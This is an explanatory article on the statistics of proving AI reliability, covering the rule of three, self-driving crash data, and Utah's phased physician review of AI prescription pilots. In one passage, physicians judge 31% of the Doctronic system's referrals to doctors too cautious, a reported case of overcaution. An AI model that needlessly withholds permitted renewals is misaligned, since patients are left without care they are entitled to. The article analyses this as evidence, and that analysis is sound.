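If a model makes no errors in *n* test cases, the company can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, because a model with a higher rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

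| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 475,000 | 630,000 |

One error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. If the company finds one error in 300 invoices, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. At five minutes per invoice, checking 300 takes 25 hours, but checking 300,000 would take one person about 14 years.

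The bound is only an upper limit, and the true error rate may be far lower. A model that is good enough can still fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of processing 300 invoices without an error. A company that expects a few errors should therefore plan a larger test that allows for them.

Repeating the test until the model passes defeats its purpose. A model with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing the 300-invoice test, so if the company tries ten such models, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

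The rule also assumes that the checker notices every error in the test cases. If the checker catches a share *k* of the errors, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *k*). At a catch rate of 50%, finding no errors in 300 invoices rules out error rates above 2%, rather than 1%. At 13.6%, the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, it rules out only rates above about 7%.

### Do the test cases resemble real use?

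A bound on the error rate applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose 30 of 3,000 test invoices were handwritten and the model made no errors. The bound is then 0.1% for the whole mix but about 10% for handwritten invoices. If handwritten invoices later make up half of the company's work, the 0.1% bound no longer applies.

The cases must also be independent. A hundred invoices with the same layout from one supplier may provide little more evidence than one, because the model will probably read all of them correctly or make the same mistake on each.

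An update to the model can invalidate the evidence, because the company tested the old version. Rerunning the old test cases will show whether the update broke something that used to work, but developers may have tuned the new model on those cases. Running both versions on the same new invoices takes less work than starting again. The new model can be wrong where the old one was right only if their answers differ, so its error rate can't exceed the old rate plus the share of differing answers. If the old model's error rate was at most 0.1% and the answers differ on 20 of 10,000 invoices, the new rate is at most about 0.3%, apart from sampling error. Reviewing those 20 invoices could lower that limit.

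### Failures too rare to find by testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) showed that testing quickly becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies of the software running continuously, it would take about 34 years.

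Having separate teams write several versions of a program could save testing time only if the versions fail independently. Two versions that each failed once in 100,000 hours would then very rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli argued that independence cannot simply be assumed, and that confirming it at such low rates would take as much testing as the original problem.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, did the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

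Driverless fleets are now large enough to bring the first of these figures within reach. Waymo, the largest US operator, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, when its cars were driving about two million miles a week. Its fleet has since grown, but even at that pace it would have reached about 250 million miles by December 2026.

But distance alone isn't enough, because each death raises the bound. With no deaths in those first 127 million miles, the bound would still be 2.4 deaths per 100 million, more than twice the human rate. At least two people had died in crashes in which other vehicles ran into a Waymo car, and counting both raises the bound to about five per 100 million. Waymo could reasonably exclude crashes its cars didn't cause, but it would then have to exclude such crashes from the human rate too.

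Crash data are more informative about injuries than about deaths, because injuries are much more common. In a Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. This is good evidence that the cars were safer on those roads, but it doesn't cover snow or cities where the cars had never driven, and the software changed during the study.

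A system with a low crash rate can also have a fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software. Parents would want these violations to be much rarer than minor collisions, but crash counts leave them out unless they cause a crash.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

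Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product. In January 2026, the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the programme as the first state-approved one in the US to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

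The system handles 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of about 190 drugs. It verifies the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about symptoms, side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The parties signed the contract in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

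1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement names benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figures for them. A later pilot with another company, Legion Health, requires physician agreement with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Legion could pass the first stage with as many as four disagreements, which would leave a true disagreement rate of nearly 4% plausible.

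The contract as signed set a single total of 250 patients for Doctronic, although Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported in January that the number was 250 in each drug class. The state has since changed this, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so that each medication group moves to the second phase separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. Each move still needs the state's approval.

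The change makes the evidence much stronger for less common drugs. Under the old rule, Doctronic could have reached 250 patients with blood pressure pills and hardly any blood thinners. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so if each class is a group, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. But the rule now counts prescriptions rather than patients, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that many patients quickly return for a second or third. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, all of their renewals could be wrong for the same reason.

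### Why reports give both 91% and 97%

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Physicians considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

The 91% and 97% agreement figures come from different ways of counting the recommended renewals. The first physician agreed with the AI in 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases and sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them. The part of the state's data sheet reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) confirms that 97% is the share in which at least one of the two physicians agreed.

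The 91% is the better measure of agreement with a single physician. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the figure, in this case to 97%. If the second physician had read every case and disagreed with the AI as often as the first, both would have agreed with it in only about 85% of cases.

### New prescriptions for acne

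In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photos of their face and answer health questions. The system can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer anyone who meets a *hard stop*, such as being under 18, being pregnant or breastfeeding, or having severe acne.

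The first stage covers 100 patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, whose account comes from Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul. In the second stage, physicians review prescriptions after the AI has issued them to about 500 more patients. The state's FAQ adds who reviews and what each step depends on:

| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
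|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 100 patients |
| Who reviews | One Utah-licensed physician | Two independent Utah-licensed physicians |
| What permits the next stage | Meeting benchmarks, plus state approval | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops, plus an application to the state |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | About the next 500 patients |
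| Later sampling | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |

If Nolla misses a benchmark, it can't move to the next stage. It must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe harm to a patient within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing every prescription before it is issued. The state can end either pilot at any time, for any reason.

The requirement of no missed hard stops is weaker than it sounds because it tests the system only on patients who should have triggered one. If five of the first 100 patients were pregnant and the system stopped all five, the true miss rate for pregnant patients could be as high as 45%. (This figure comes from the full equation because the rule of three is too rough for so few cases.) Nolla could learn far more by running several hundred invented patients with hard stops through the system before it handled a real one. Fadul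 says that the company tested more than 10,000 cases in advance, which may have included many with hard stops.

The 95% threshold is loose as well. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be about 10%.

### Are 100, 250 or 500 cases enough?

If physicians find no serious error in any of the reviewed cases, the rule of three gives these bounds:

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | If reviewers catch half of serious errors | Serious errors per 10,000 prescriptions at the rate in column two |
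|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 24 |

These bounds could be acceptable for acne creams if the worst likely result is sore skin. Irritation usually stops when the patient stops using the cream, and Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins. The bounds are much too loose for the rare patient whom the cream could seriously harm, so the hard stops matter more than the overall error rate.

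They are also too loose for the riskier drugs on Doctronic's list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) recorded concerns about bleeding in patients on three drugs that reduce clotting, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Suppose Doctronic renews such drugs 10,000 times a year and the state will accept one serious error among them. The tolerable rate without prior review is 0.01%. Showing that Doctronic meets it would take 30,000 cases without a serious error, 120 times the number in the first phase.

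The state responded to these concerns mainly by changing what the system may do. The memo proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, and it is no longer there. For the three anti-clotting drugs, the memo proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, a 30-day limit on the first supply, and a physician visit after about 90 days. These limits make sense because they reduce harm even if the AI's error rate is unknown.

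Defenders of the pilot can object that no doctor has passed a test of 30,000 renewals either. According to the memo, doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can supply emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Delay also harms patients. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, though only some of them lacked a renewal.

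The fairest standard would therefore be whether patients do better with the AI than with the care they would otherwise get. But comparing the AI with doctors doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. If doctors make a serious error in 0.1% of renewals, even an AI that made none would have to handle about 3,000 renewals before anyone could conclude that it was no worse. Nobody in Utah has published how often doctors make such errors.

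The stages can still limit the harm while evidence builds up. After *n* cases without a serious error, the next *m* cases without prior review should contain no more than about 3*m* ÷ *n* serious errors on average, even at the highest plausible rate. If each stage is as large as all the earlier ones together, the limit is about three errors. Doctronic's original second phase was four times as large as its first, so the limit would be about 12. Physicians who review the cases soon afterwards could catch some of these errors before they hurt anyone, since a patient given a 90-day supply of the wrong pills may have taken only a few by then.

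Reviews in the last phase could easily miss a change in the error rate. If Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 5%, they check 50. If an update raised the serious error rate to 1%, that month's sample would have only a 39% chance of including a serious error. Reviewing 10% would raise the chance to 63%.

Updates are likely, because the contract provides for "continuous system optimization", including feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. The contract's phase rules don't restart the count after a change. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it was too cautious. Such tuning might well help patients, but it changes the decisions that physicians reviewed in the first phase. The state could require Doctronic to run the old and new versions on recent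 cases and have physicians review every renewal that only the new version would approve.

### Does a doctor's agreement show that the AI was right?

Utah relies on physician agreement because it is quick to measure and because doctors' judgement largely defines acceptable care. Waiting for patients to come to harm would take months and miss many errors. But disagreement isn't always an AI error. In most of the cases where the first physician wanted more information, the second thought the renewal was appropriate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also states in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the disagreements reported in the first months carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk".

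Agreement between the AI and its reviewers is weaker evidence that the AI was right. Doctronic's reviewers judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so they often lacked the same facts it did. According to the memo, the prescription database records what pharmacies have dispensed but not laboratory results or new diagnoses. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI and the physician could both approve a dangerous renewal, which would count as agreement in the pilot.

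A physician who sees the recommendation first may also accept it too readily, as the radiologists did with wrong mammogram ratings. The published results came from Doctronic's own physicians, who have an interest in the pilot's success. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review.

During the first phase, physicians are there to stop the AI's mistakes before they reach patients, so an absence of reported harm is weak evidence that the AI itself is safe. The number of dangerous renewals the physicians stopped is more useful.

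Before the pilot, Doctronic cited in its proposal a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. A weakness of this evidence is that urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-term condition has changed. According to the memo, missing records matter most for long-term conditions.

A better test would give independent physicians the patient's full medical record and ask for their decision before they see the AI's. The state could do this for a few hundred randomly chosen renewals, with extra cases for the riskiest drugs. It could also plant dangerous renewals to measure how many the regular reviewers catch. The memo did not require Doctronic to obtain full records for every patient, since about a fifth of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, but an evaluation could use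 patients who have records.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every prescription renewal requires a clinical reassessment of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

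The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said suspension was unnecessary because a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. They added that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the AI carries out the kind of assessment the board described. They also invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals.

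That was a reasonable answer to the immediate risk, provided the physicians were catching the AI's mistakes. It was a much weaker answer for the later phases, when renewals go out before any physician review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made this criticism in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

The board has since gained more influence. It set up a working group that meets the AI office regularly, and its members helped develop the Nolla pilot. That pilot has two reviewers and published thresholds, whereas Doctronic's agreement had one reviewer and no figures. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, so the state can still set a maximum rate of serious errors for each medication group before it lets the AI send those renewals without prior review.
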